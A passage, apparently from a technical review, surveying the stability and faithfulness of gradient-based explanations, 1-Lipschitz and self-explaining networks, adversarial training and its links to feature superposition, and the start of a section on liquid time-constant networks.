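never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11. Moving the input from 0 to 0.00314 changes the output by only 0.00314, while the slope goes from 11 to −9. If a network has ripples like this in many directions, its saliency map will look like noise even though every slope in it is correct.

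ReLU seems to be one cause, because its slope jumps between 0 and 1. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, trained image classifiers that differed only in how far they had smoothed this jump. They measured the complexity of each saliency map by its expected frequency,

∫ ω S(ω) dω,

where S(ω) is the strength of patterns in the map at spatial frequency ω, so fine grain gives a high value. On three image datasets, with ten training runs for each, smoother activation functions gave maps with lower expected frequency on average. At least some of the noise therefore comes from the network and is not an error in the map.

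A Lipschitz limit alone does not remove ripples. Dividing the function above by 11 makes it 1-Lipschitz, but all its slopes shrink by the same factor, so a map rescaled for display would look the same. The limit helps when training also rewards large differences between the classes' scores, because ripples use up slope that could otherwise separate the classes. After the division, the function rises on average by only 1/11 per unit of distance, while the ripple-free function f(x) = x has the same maximum slope and rises by 1.

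### A loss from optimal transport

Serrurier and colleagues use a loss that rewards this kind of separation. It comes from optimal transport, the problem of moving one collection of points onto another with as little total movement as possible. There are two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and the network f outputs a single number whose sign decides the class. Training minimises

(mean of f over class −1) − (mean of f over class 1) + λ · (mean of max(0, m − y·f(x))).

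The first two terms push the average scores of the two classes apart. An unconstrained network could lower these terms without limit by scaling up its output. In a 1-Lipschitz network, two points' scores cannot differ by more than the distance between the points. The gap between the average scores therefore cannot exceed the smallest average distance achievable by matching one class to the other.

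The last term is a hinge loss. It penalises every example whose score is not on the correct side of zero by at least m, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose class 1 has points at 2 and 4, and class −1 has points at −2 and −4. With f(x) = x, the average scores are 3 and −3, so the first two terms give −6. This is the lowest possible value, because matching the points of one class to those of the other moves each point by at least 6 on average. However, f(x) = x − 10 also gives −6, even though it puts all four points in class −1. With m = 1, the hinge term distinguishes the two functions by adding nothing for f(x) = x and 4λ for f(x) = x − 10.

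### Following the gradient to the decision boundary

For a function that minimises this loss exactly, Serrurier and colleagues prove that the point

x − f(x)∇f(x)

lies on the decision boundary, where f is zero. In the example, the point at 4 has a score of 4 and a gradient of 1, so the formula gives 4 − 4 × 1 = 0. For the point at −2, it gives −2 − (−2) × 1 = 0. The formula fails for functions that are not optimal. With f(x) = x/2, the boundary is still at zero, but the formula takes the point at 4 only as far as 4 − 2 × ½ = 3.

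The proof uses the matching between the classes. Suppose it pairs a point x in class 1 with a point z in class −1. The best f differs across each pair by as much as the 1-Lipschitz limit allows, so f(x) − f(z) equals the distance from x to z. Since f can never change faster than a rate of 1, it must fall at exactly that rate along the straight line from x to z. The gradient at x therefore has length 1 and points directly away from z, and f reaches zero at a distance of f(x) along the line. No shorter route to zero exists, because a 1-Lipschitz function cannot fall by f(x) over a shorter distance.

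The gradient thus gives the direction of the smallest change that flips the decision. In an ordinary network, this change is often an imperceptible pattern that means nothing to a person. Here it moves the input towards a matched example of the other class, so Serrurier and colleagues treat it as a counterfactual explanation. The matched example may not be the nearest one, because the matching minimises the average distance over all pairs.

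The boundary result assumes a gap between the classes, an exact optimum f, and a margin m less than twice the gap. The limit on m seems too loose. In the example, the gap is 4, so m = 7 is allowed. But with that margin, f(x) = x − 3 has the same loss as f(x) = x, even though it misclassifies the point at 2. A smaller margin, such as 1, rules this function out.

Real networks satisfy these assumptions only approximately. The result also covers only two classes, while the ImageNet model has 1,000 and needs a modified loss that compares each class with its strongest competing classes. In a two-dimensional test with classes shaped like concentric snowflakes, the predicted points fell on the learned boundary.

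### Tests on images

Serrurier and colleagues compared 1-Lipschitz networks with ordinary networks of similar design on four sets of images. To test fidelity, they replaced groups of image regions with noise and correlated the fall in the score with the importance that the map gave to those regions. To test stability, they made small random changes to each image and computed one minus the rank correlation between the old and new maps. A value of 0 means that the pixels keep the same order of importance, and 1 means that the two orders are unrelated. The results for plain saliency maps were:

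| Images | Fidelity, 1-Lipschitz (higher is better) | Fidelity, ordinary | Change in map, 1-Lipschitz (lower is better) | Change in map, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.156 | −0.001 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| Faces (moustache or none) | 0.244 | 0.052 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | 0.240 | 0.004 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The 1-Lipschitz networks did better throughout, though their advantage in fidelity on cats and dogs was tiny. Their maps are still far from stable. On ImageNet, the maps of two nearly identical images have a rank correlation of only about 0.40.

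The result also depends on the measure. In another test, Serrurier and colleagues started from a blank image and restored the pixels of a face in order of importance. Saliency maps ranked last of six explanation methods for both kinds of network. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the Lipschitz limit, because the two kinds of network also differed in their losses, activation functions and normalisation.

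The most striking result concerns people. A dataset called ClickMe records which parts of about 200,000 ImageNet pictures people find important for recognising the object. The score is the rank correlation between these records and a network's saliency maps, divided by how well people agree with each other:

| Network | Alignment with people | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.33 | 76.0% |
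| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.33 | 74.8% |
| ResNet-50, trained to match human maps | 0.44 | 77.0% |
| 1-Lipschitz ResNet-50 | 0.54 | 67.0% |
| 1-Lipschitz ResNet-50, larger | 0.57 | 70.0% |

The 1-Lipschitz networks matched people better than a network trained for that purpose, despite being less accurate.

Serrurier and colleagues also made counterfactual images by moving along the gradient. On faces, this visibly opened or closed a mouth and added or removed a moustache. But the published face images use 5, 10 or 20 times the boundary formula's step of f(x)∇f(x), so they exaggerate the change that would flip an ideal network's decision. The method did not produce convincing counterfactuals on ImageNet, which the researchers think may be due to the number of classes.

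### Whether retrained models give the same explanation

A saliency map that is stable for one network may still change after the network is retrained. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, tested this by training five copies of a classifier, each on a different four-fifths of the data. For every image, they compared the map from the copy not trained on it with the maps from the copies that were. They measured the distance between two maps as one minus the absolute value of their rank correlation.

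They sorted the distances into two sets. In the first, both copies classified the image correctly, so their explanations should be similar. In the second, only one copy was right, so the explanations should differ. The first measure, mean generalisability, is

1 / (1 + average distance in the first set).

The second, relative consistency, measures how well a threshold on the distance separates the two sets. For each threshold, p is the share of distances at or below it that come from the first set, and q is the share of distances above it that come from the second. Relative consistency is the largest value of p + q − 1. Suppose the first set contains distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the second contains 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.2, all three distances at or below it come from the first set, so p = 1, and four of the five above it come from the second, so q = 0.8.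 Relative consistency is therefore 1 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.8, since no other threshold gives a higher value.

The second measure, consistency, guards against maps that are stable because they don't depend on the network. The outline-tracing method imagined in the first section would score perfectly on generalisability but get no credit for consistency, because its maps would stay the same when the copies made different predictions.

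On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the relative consistency of saliency maps was 0.15 for ResNet-18 and 0.81 for a 1-Lipschitz network. Integrated gradients improved from 0.11 to 0.60. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.67, and a variant called Grad-CAM++ got worse, from 0.49 to 0.24. Generalisability also improved for every method except Grad-CAM++.

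These differences are large, but the networks compared are not well matched. The 1-Lipschitz network had only three convolutional layers, and small networks may agree more across training runs with or without a Lipschitz limit. An ordinary network with the same three layers would have been a better control. The absolute generalisability scores are also puzzling. The stated distance cannot exceed 1, so no score should be below 0.5, but ResNet-18's saliency maps scored 0.45.

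Fel and colleagues also damaged their classifiers by adding noise to the weights or by training on wrong labels. Both new measures fell as the damage increased, while a standard fidelity score hardly changed. An explanation can be faithful to a broken network, so a high fidelity score does not show that the network has learned anything sensible.

### A bounded output with an unbounded explanation

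The function f(x) = |x| is 1-Lipschitz, but its gradient is −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive inputs, so −0.001 and 0.001 have the same output but opposite gradient explanations.

The 1-Lipschitz construction can represent the function |x|. A first layer can turn x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2). GroupSort2 puts the smaller value first, and a final layer subtracts the first value from the second and divides by √2, which gives |x|. No layer increases the distance between two inputs.

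Bounding the explanation requires a separate condition,

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ β · ‖x − y‖,

which limits how fast the gradient can change. The function √(x² + 0.01) is nearly equal to |x| away from zero and satisfies this condition with β = 10. Its gradient is about −0.01 at −0.001 and 0.01 at 0.001, so the jump is gone.

However, the jump can be informative. Suppose a network computes |x| − 1 to decide whether a measurement is abnormally high or low. The smallest change that makes the measurement abnormal is an increase to 1 if x = 0.01, but a decrease to −1 if x = −0.01. The boundary formula gives both answers correctly because the gradient changes sign. A smoothed gradient close to zero would incorrectly make the measurement look almost unimportant.

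### Changing the map but not the prediction

Because the gradient can change much faster than the output, an attacker can alter a saliency map without visibly altering the image or the prediction. The attacker searches for a small change δ that makes ∇f(x + δ) as different as possible from ∇f(x), while keeping f(x + δ) close to f(x). For example, a shift of 0.00314 reverses the sign of the rippled function's slope. An image has thousands of pixels, so the attacker has many directions to try.

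*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of explanation methods, reports that attackers can produce arbitrary maps this way with negligible changes to the prediction. Someone could therefore hide the real basis of a decision from an auditor who relies on the map.

Explanations can be unstable even without an attacker. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) added slight random noise to a picture of a handwritten digit. The probability of the predicted digit changed by at most 0.0001, but the maps from standard explanation methods changed considerably.

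### Networks that supply their own explanation

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola responded by building the explanation into the network. In its simplest form, a self-explaining network computes

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x).

Each hᵢ measures how strongly a concept is present, and each coefficient θᵢ gives that concept's influence on the answer. The explanation is the list of concepts and their coefficients. The model resembles a linear model, except that a neural network computes new coefficients for every input.

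The form alone guarantees nothing. With one concept, h(x) = x, almost any function fits it if the coefficient is f(x)/x. Training therefore includes a stability penalty,

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖,

where J(x) contains the slopes of the concepts with respect to the input. When the concepts are the inputs themselves, the penalty is just the distance between the gradient and the coefficients. For example, a network could write x² as θ(x) · x with θ(x) = x. At x = 2, the coefficient is 2 but the true slope is 4, so the penalty is 2. The coefficient understates the effect of a change because it changes too.

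The penalty makes the coefficients match the slope at each point, but this doesn't always make them change slowly. For example, if θ(x) is −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, then θ(x) · x = |x|. The coefficient equals the slope everywhere except at zero, so the penalty is zero everywhere else, even though the explanation jumps from −1 to 1 as x crosses zero.

In practice, the penalty improved stability. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched near each input for the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the concepts. By this measure, explanations from self-explaining networks were consistently and substantially more stable than those that other methods produced for ordinary networks. On handwritten digits, the strongest penalty lowered accuracy only slightly, from 99.11% to 98.7%.

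For images, the network learns its own concepts, and people have to work out what they mean from the examples that activate them most. One concept in the digit network seemed to represent diagonal strokes, which are common in sevens. The concepts in a network for small photographs mostly captured colours and simple patterns. That network mistook a deer for a ship, apparently because of a blue background. Explanations like this can be useful, but stable coefficients do not make the concepts clearer.

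### Training a network to suit its explanations

Another approach keeps the ordinary architecture and changes only the loss. In *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019) used this approach to train networks that suit explanation methods such as LIME. LIME samples points around an input, fits a linear model to the network's outputs at those points, and presents the coefficients as the explanation. The explanation is misleading if the network is far from linear near the input.

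During training, one method samples points around each example, fits the best linear function to the network's outputs, and adds the mean squared error of that fit to the loss. For |x| at the points −1, 0 and 1, the outputs are 1, 0 and 1, so the best line is flat at 2/3 and its mean squared error is 2/9. For 100x the error is zero, although its Lipschitz constant is 100. A Lipschitz limit discourages steepness, so this penalty, which discourages bends, is better suited to the problem with |x|, whose slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero.

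The table shows results for LIME on test data. Infidelity is the mean squared error of the explanation around an input, and instability is the mean squared change in the explanation between nearby inputs. Lower is better for every number.

| Data | Training | Prediction error | Infidelity | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | ordinary | 0.14 | 0.140 | 0.0047 |
| House prices | with penalty | 0.15 | 0.057 | 0.0012 |
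| Wine quality | ordinary | 0.65 | 0.033 | 0.0013 |
| Wine quality | with penalty | 0.64 | 0.0025 | 0.00007 |
| Song release years | ordinary | 0.583 | 0.117 | 0.0368 |
| Song release years | with penalty | 0.557 | 0.029 | 0.0017 |

Standard penalties on weight size, including the absolute-value penalty that produces zeros in the elastic net, did not have this effect. Encouraging sparse weights in general therefore did not make these networks easier to explain locally.

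The user study is more informative than the improvement in the measure, since training against a measure can be expected to improve it. Participants had to raise a house's predicted price into a target range by changing one feature at a time, guided by LIME's explanations. They did this side by side for an ordinary network and one trained with the penalty. The 54 participants whose data the researchers kept needed an average of 11.45 steps with the ordinary network and 8.00 with the penalized one. Asked which explanations were more useful, 28 chose the penalized network's, 11 chose the ordinary network's, and 15 had no preference.

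This is good evidence that the penalty helps people predict the effects of small changes. The study hid the feature names to keep participants from using their own knowledge of houses, so it does not show whether they understood why the network valued a house as it did.

For images, Plumb and colleagues instead penalised changes in the output around each example. On handwritten digits, this lowered the instability of saliency maps from 6.94 to 0.0008 without reducing accuracy. This drop probably exaggerates the benefit. Instability is a squared distance between gradients, so shrinking all gradients tenfold lowers it a hundredfold without changing how the maps look.

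### Smooth maps and faithful maps

People who cannot retrain a network can still smooth its saliency maps. A common method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients. For the rippled function, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives an average slope of almost exactly 1, which matches the overall trend well. But for |x| at x = 0.1, where the true slope is 1, a standard deviation of 0.1 gives an average of 0.68, and a standard deviation of 1 gives 0.08, which makes an important input look irrelevant.

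Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, analysed this trade-off mathematically. As the noise level σ rises, their upper bound on how much the map depends on individual training examples falls. Their upper bound on the difference between the smoothed and original maps grows in proportion to σ√m, where m is the number of input values. The actual dependence and difference may be smaller than these bounds. In experiments with networks trained on separate parts of ImageNet, smoothing likewise made the networks' maps more alike but could move them far from the original gradients.

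Ye and Farnia suggest that the right balance depends on the purpose. Someone using a network to discover which part of a medical scan indicates a disease wants a map that does not depend on one training run. Someone investigating a particular mistake needs to know what that network did, including the ripples, because they may have caused it.

Mehrpanah and colleagues call the same problem an explanation gap, because a smoothed map describes a smoothed substitute for the network. They measure the gap as the difference in expected frequency between the substitute's map and the original network's map. This measures how much fine detail the smoothing removed, but two maps with equal expected frequencies could highlight different objects, so a gap of zero would not prove that the smoothed map is faithful.

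Training a smoother network avoids the substitution, since its plain gradient is already simple. The 1-Lipschitz networks of Serrurier and colleagues provide some evidence of this. On faces, the distance between the plain map and the SmoothGrad map was 0.0003, compared with 0.14 for the ordinary network. On ImageNet, however, the distance was only about 14% smaller than the ordinary network's. As with sparse training, the maps explain a new network rather than the original.

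### Whether a human-looking map is a true one

Serrurier and colleagues take the close match with human attention as a sign that 1-Lipschitz networks rely less on spurious correlations. That may be right, but smooth maps could also match human attention because they tend to cover the whole object, whatever the network uses to recognise it. For the earlier classifier that recognises ballplayers by a chain-link fence, a faithful map would highlight the fence and so match human attention poorly.

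A test with a known answer can help to separate these explanations. In the BlockMNIST dataset, each image contains a digit and a second block that carries no information about the class. A faithful map of an accurate classifier should mostly ignore the second block. The table shows the percentage of the most important pixels that fall in it:

| Network | Top 5% of pixels | Top 20% of pixels | Top 30% of pixels |
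|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.5 | 47.5 | 48.4 |
| Adversarially trained | below 1 | 16.7 | 29.9 |
| 1-Lipschitz | below 1 | 16.8 | 32.9 |

The ordinary network's map is nearly useless, while the 1-Lipschitz network's strongest pixels are almost all on the digit. The figures for the other two networks come from an earlier study, so the comparison may not be well matched. Still, the result suggests that the 1-Lipschitz map shows what the network uses, at least in a simple task where the right answer matches the human answer.

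A harder test would separate what the network relies on from what people look at. Researchers could train a 1-Lipschitz network on photographs in which a fence always appears behind ballplayers, edit the images to confirm that the network relies on the fence, and check whether the map highlights it. If the map highlighted the player instead, its resemblance to human attention would be misleading.

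Even a faithful saliency map may not help users much. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), reports that saliency maps and similar methods helped real users find biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones. It proposes two explanations. One is that networks do not reason enough like people, which is a reason to constrain them to be 1-Lipschitz. The other is that a map shows which parts of the input influence the output but not what the network detects there.

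There may also be no single true map. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also cite a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Each method measures something somewhat different. In an ideal 1-Lipschitz network, the gradient correctly gives the smallest change that would flip the decision. If that change is concentrated on a dog's head, the user still has to find out whether the network responds to the ears, the fur or the collar.

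## Adversarial training and the packing of features

Researchers can also make a network more stable without changing its architecture, by training it on inputs altered to cause errors. In image classifiers, a side effect of this adversarial training is that people can often recognise what the gradients show. Since 2025, several researchers have tried to explain the stability and the clearer gradients by a reduction in superposition. The evidence for this is fairly strong in toy models and mixed in real ones.

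### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the examples as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where x is an input, y is its label, L is the loss and δ is a change to the input of size ε or less. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made this min-max problem its central object of study, and argued that the first step is to specify exactly which changes an attacker may make.

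For each input, the training program takes a few steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest, moving the result back to within ε of the original if it goes further. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered input.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, use a simple case to show how adversarial training changes what a classifier learns. Each label is 1 or −1, and one input matches it 95% of the time. Many other inputs are almost pure noise, shifted slightly towards the label. With 10,000 of these weak inputs, noise of standard deviation 1 and a shift of 0.03, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who moves every input by 0.06 can reverse the average, and a classifier that relies on it is then almost always wrong. The same attack can't change the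 sign of the first input. Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that relies on the weak inputs, which Tsipras and colleagues call non-robust features, while adversarial training produces one that relies on the robust first input and is right 95% of the time.

Adversarial training encourages stability but doesn't guarantee it. The search may miss the worst change, and it covers only the training examples and changes no larger than ε. Tsipras and colleagues note that many training methods that seemed to make networks robust later proved ineffective. By contrast, the output of a 1-Lipschitz network can't change by more than the input does, and this holds for every input.

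### Gradients that people can recognise

In an ordinary image classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels looks like noise. Tsipras and colleagues found that in adversarially trained classifiers, this gradient matches what people see in the picture much more closely. They reasoned that people ignore tiny pixel changes, so a network that has learned to ignore them too should process images more as people do. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) added that one can approximately reconstruct an image from a robust network's internal features and visualise those features directly.

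The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) noted that the early evidence consisted mostly of pictures and that nobody had studied in depth how robust models relate to human perception. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compared gradients visually and found those of adversarially trained networks only slightly easier to interpret than those of ordinary networks. Networks trained with a direct penalty on their gradients did much better. Later measurements are also mixed. Serrurier and colleagues reported that adversarial training made saliency maps more faithful on BlockMNIST but brought them no closer to human attention on ImageNet.

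Gradients do not always get clearer as a network gets more robust. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports recognisable gradients in networks that were trained only against very small changes and were not highly robust. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) found that excessive robustness made both the gradients and the accuracy worse.

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) attributes the improvement to gradients that lie closer to the set of realistic images. This describes how the gradients change, but not what changes inside the network.

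### How small pushes add up

Superposition is a candidate for that internal change. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give an example with three features in two dimensions. With names added, the directions are

cat = (1, 0), dog = (0, 1), grass = (0.71, −0.71).

The network reads "cat" from the first unit and "dog" from the second, and answers with the larger. Grass adds to the first unit and subtracts from the second, so an attacker can use it to tip the balance:

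| | Cat | Dog | Grass | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | dog |
| After the attack | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.507 | 0.493 | cat |

The altered input still contains more dog than cat, so the new answer is wrong. If grass had its own unit, the attacker would have to raise cat and lower dog by more than 0.1 each, and "cat" would then be the right answer.

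The overlap that makes this network fragile also makes its saliency maps misleading. The cat score minus the dog score is cat − dog + 1.41 × grass, so its gradient is (1, −1, 1.41). A saliency map would mark grass as the most important input, although grass has nothing to do with whether the animal is a cat or a dog. The same gradient is also the most efficient direction of attack.

An attacker gains little from one interfering feature, but the effect grows with the number of features. Suppose 400 features each overlap by 0.1 with the direction that separates cat from dog. Pushing each of them by 0.01 moves the score by 400 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.4, while the total change has a length of only 0.01 × √400 = 0.2. A push of that length straight along the cat–dog direction would move the score by 0.2. On ordinary inputs, few features are active at once, so the interference is small and the network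 can learn biases that suppress it, but an attacker can activate hundreds of features together.

The direction in which each feature is stored matters as well as the amount of superposition. If grass were stored at (0.71, 0.71), the network would still have three features in two units, but grass would raise both units equally and so would not help change the classification from dog to cat.

### Changing superposition and changing robustness

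Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in both directions on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. They varied the amount of superposition across 30 networks by changing how often features were present in the training data, from 10% of the time to always. They then attacked each network with changes a tenth as large as a typical input. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite pairs.

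The reverse test used new networks trained on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These robust networks had less superposition at a given rarity of features. In the pair of networks compared in detail, the average interference between features was about half as large in the robust one.

It is less clear that the remaining features were better separated. The measure of superposition adds up the squared lengths of the feature directions and divides by the number of units. A represented feature has a length of about 1, a dropped one about 0, and the number of units was always 20. The measure can therefore fall only if the network represents fewer features or represents them more weakly. Dropping features also lowers the average interference. If a network keeps 70% of its features, only 49% of the pairs remain, which would roughly halve the average over all pairs even if the angles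 between the remaining features stayed the same.

Nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis could test only one direction there. They trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 ImageNet classifiers that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. The more robust the classifier, the more accurately an autoencoder with a fixed number of active features could reconstruct its activations. In the last group of layers, strong attacks also activated 351 autoencoder features on average, compared with 126 for clean images. Both results fit the theory, but reconstruction error is an indirect measure of superposition. Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of another reason for it to fall, but that is not a strong argument because activations could become easier to compress in many ways.

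### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues asked more specifically whether the overlaps between features predict the exact form of an attack. In their toy task, each class has its own inputs, and the right answer is the class whose inputs have the largest total. They could therefore recompute the right answer after every attack and count only real errors.

The best attack derived from the network's weights closely matched the attacks that a standard search found. Their average cosine similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two units and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 units, compared with about zero for random directions. When the network had as many units as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks worked. With the width fixed at two units, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight.

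The theory also helps explain why an attack on one network often works on another. When the inputs of neighbouring classes tended to occur together, separately trained networks arranged their classes almost identically, and 98% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were independent, the arrangements differed and only 5% of attacks transferred.

The results for image classifiers are weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with a bottleneck of a few units just before the final layer. With two units, the overlaps between classes predicted well how an attack would shift the scores of classes other than the original and the target (a correlation of 0.89), but with ten units the correlation was only 0.16.

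Ordinary accuracy rose from 57.6% with two units to 89.1% with ten, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. The wider networks should have been much harder to attack if superposition in this layer were the main cause of fragility. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that a lack of capacity is not the only cause. The result also suggests that relieving superposition in one layer does little to protect a network, either because the earlier layers still have it or because fragility has other causes. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

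### When robust networks use more features

If robustness requires less superposition, adversarial training should always reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it doesn't. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and compute each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation. The number of effective features is

F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

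and dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. Four features with equal shares count as 4 effective features, so a layer of two neurons would have a score of 2. If one feature has 70% of the activation and the others have 10% each, F is about 2.6 and the score is 1.3. In toy models with known superposition, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the reference values.

Bereska and colleagues then trained networks of several kinds and widths against attacks of increasing strength. Adversarial training as much as doubled the number of effective features on two-class tasks, but lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Single-layer networks with 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained features even on ten-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features and the deepest layers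 gained up to four times as many.

They interpret this to mean that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and removes features when capacity is short. This could reconcile the results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet-18s distinguished 1,000 classes rather than ten. However, some results don't fit this interpretation. Moderate adversarial training sometimes increased the number of features before stronger training reduced it, and two-class networks occasionally had fewer features than three-class ones.

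F can also rise without an increase in the number of features. In the example above, the same four features count as 2.6 or 4 depending on how evenly the network uses them. The analysis of trends also combines clean and attacked inputs, and attacks alone can activate extra features. So the result is good evidence against a universal reduction in superposition, but weaker evidence that robust networks learn new features.

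### Which features disappear

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) returned to the toy network with 100 features and 20 units to find out why adversarial training reduces superposition there. Robust networks dropped more features than ordinary ones at all four sparsity levels tested. But Elimadi chose these levels from the range where this difference appears, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

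To learn which features the network drops, Elimadi made 30 features strong, with values up to 6, and 70 weak, with values up to 0.2. The robust networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features every time. The ordinary networks dropped none at the two highest levels of sparsity.

The result is clear, but the experiment's design almost guarantees it. At the highest sparsity, about three strong features are active at a time, each with a value near 5.7. A typical input has a length of nearly 10, and an attack has a length of nearly 1, several times the largest value a weak feature can take. An attacker can easily overwhelm such a feature, and dropping it barely hurts the network's performance. The non-robust features of real images may be much more useful than these weak ones, and Elimadi states that the finding applies only to toy models so far.

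### The same language model trained both ways

A month later, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) tested whether robust training simplifies a real language model. Elimadi trained two copies of GPT-2 Small on the same billion additional tokens in the same order. For one copy, half the loss came from attacks on the vectors that represent the tokens. Attacks raised this copy's loss by 0.36, compared with 1.64 for the ordinary copy.

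The main task was to complete sentences such as "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to", where the answer is "Ann". Both models were right more than 99% of the time, so a difference in ability can't explain a difference in their circuits. Elimadi trained a sparse autoencoder of the same size on each model. In the robust model, 1,196 features were active at the important words, 26% fewer than the 1,612 in the ordinary one. The robust model's autoencoder also had a 2.65% lower reconstruction error.

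For the circuits, Elimadi ranked all 32,491 connections between attention heads and MLP layers by their estimated effect. The top-ranked connections kept their normal values, and the rest took their values from a prompt with the names swapped. The table shows how many connections each model needed to recover a given share of its preference for the right name:

| Share recovered | Ordinary model | Robust model |
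|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model has the smaller circuit only when the circuit has to be nearly complete. For a rougher account it is no simpler, and at 70% the ordinary model has the smaller circuit. Elimadi tested circuit sizes that roughly double at each step, so the fourfold gap at 90% could be anywhere from twofold to almost eightfold. But the advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in the other robust models and in a pair trained on different text.

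The pattern suggests that the last part of the ordinary model's behaviour depends on thousands of weak connections that the robust model doesn't need. One would expect this if adversarial training removes weak features, though Elimadi did not test this explanation. The result also applies to only one of the two tasks, since the robust model was clearly worse at the other, which involved comparing years.

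### Fewer features or better separated ones

A robust model may be easier to interpret because it untangles its features or because it has fewer of them. These explanations are hard to tell apart in a network with no spare units. For example, two units can't represent cat, dog and grass in mutually orthogonal directions, so the simplest way to remove all the interference is to drop one feature. If the network drops grass, each unit can stand for one animal without interference, but the network loses its information about grass.

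The evidence suggests that adversarial training makes networks represent fewer features, at least when they have limited capacity. Gorton and Lewis found that robust toy networks had less superposition than ordinary ones but arranged their features in very similar ways, which looks more like removing features than rearranging them. The smaller number of active features in GPT-2 also supports this explanation. But many of the robust toy networks were harder to attack than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement probably improved somewhat too.

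Neither reading applies to the wide networks in which Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training increased the effective number of features. They suggest that these networks may replace uninterpretable shortcuts with richer features closer to those people use, or that robust networks are easier to interpret only when their capacity is limited. They did not measure interpretability, so both suggestions remain open.

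Most of the causal evidence comes from toy models. They are the only networks in which researchers have varied superposition across the whole network and measured the effect on robustness, made attacks fail by giving every class its own dimension, or checked which features adversarial training removes. In real networks, researchers have mostly compared indirect measures after adversarial training.

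Which reading is right affects how well robust models can help explain ordinary ones. If adversarial training only separated the features, the same features would be easier to see in a robust model. If it removes features that help with prediction, the robust model lacks part of what the ordinary model does, which would also explain some of the lost accuracy. Someone who worked through the robust GPT-2's 2,000 connections would know how that model chooses "Ann", but might still not know why the ordinary one needs up to 16,000.

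## Sparse recurrent networks with bounded dynamics

A family of recurrent networks, developed mainly in Vienna and at MIT to control robots and cars, combines sparsity with stability. Each neuron connects to few others, and its equation keeps its state within fixed limits. Their designers describe these networks as interpretable down to the single neuron. The evidence gives this some support, but it is hard to tell how much either constraint helps, because the networks are also very small.

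### The liquid time-constant neuron

The state of these neurons changes continuously rather than in steps. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, define the state x of a neuron by

dx/dt = −[1/τ + f] · x + f · A,

which is the same as

dx/dt = −x/τ + f · (A − x).

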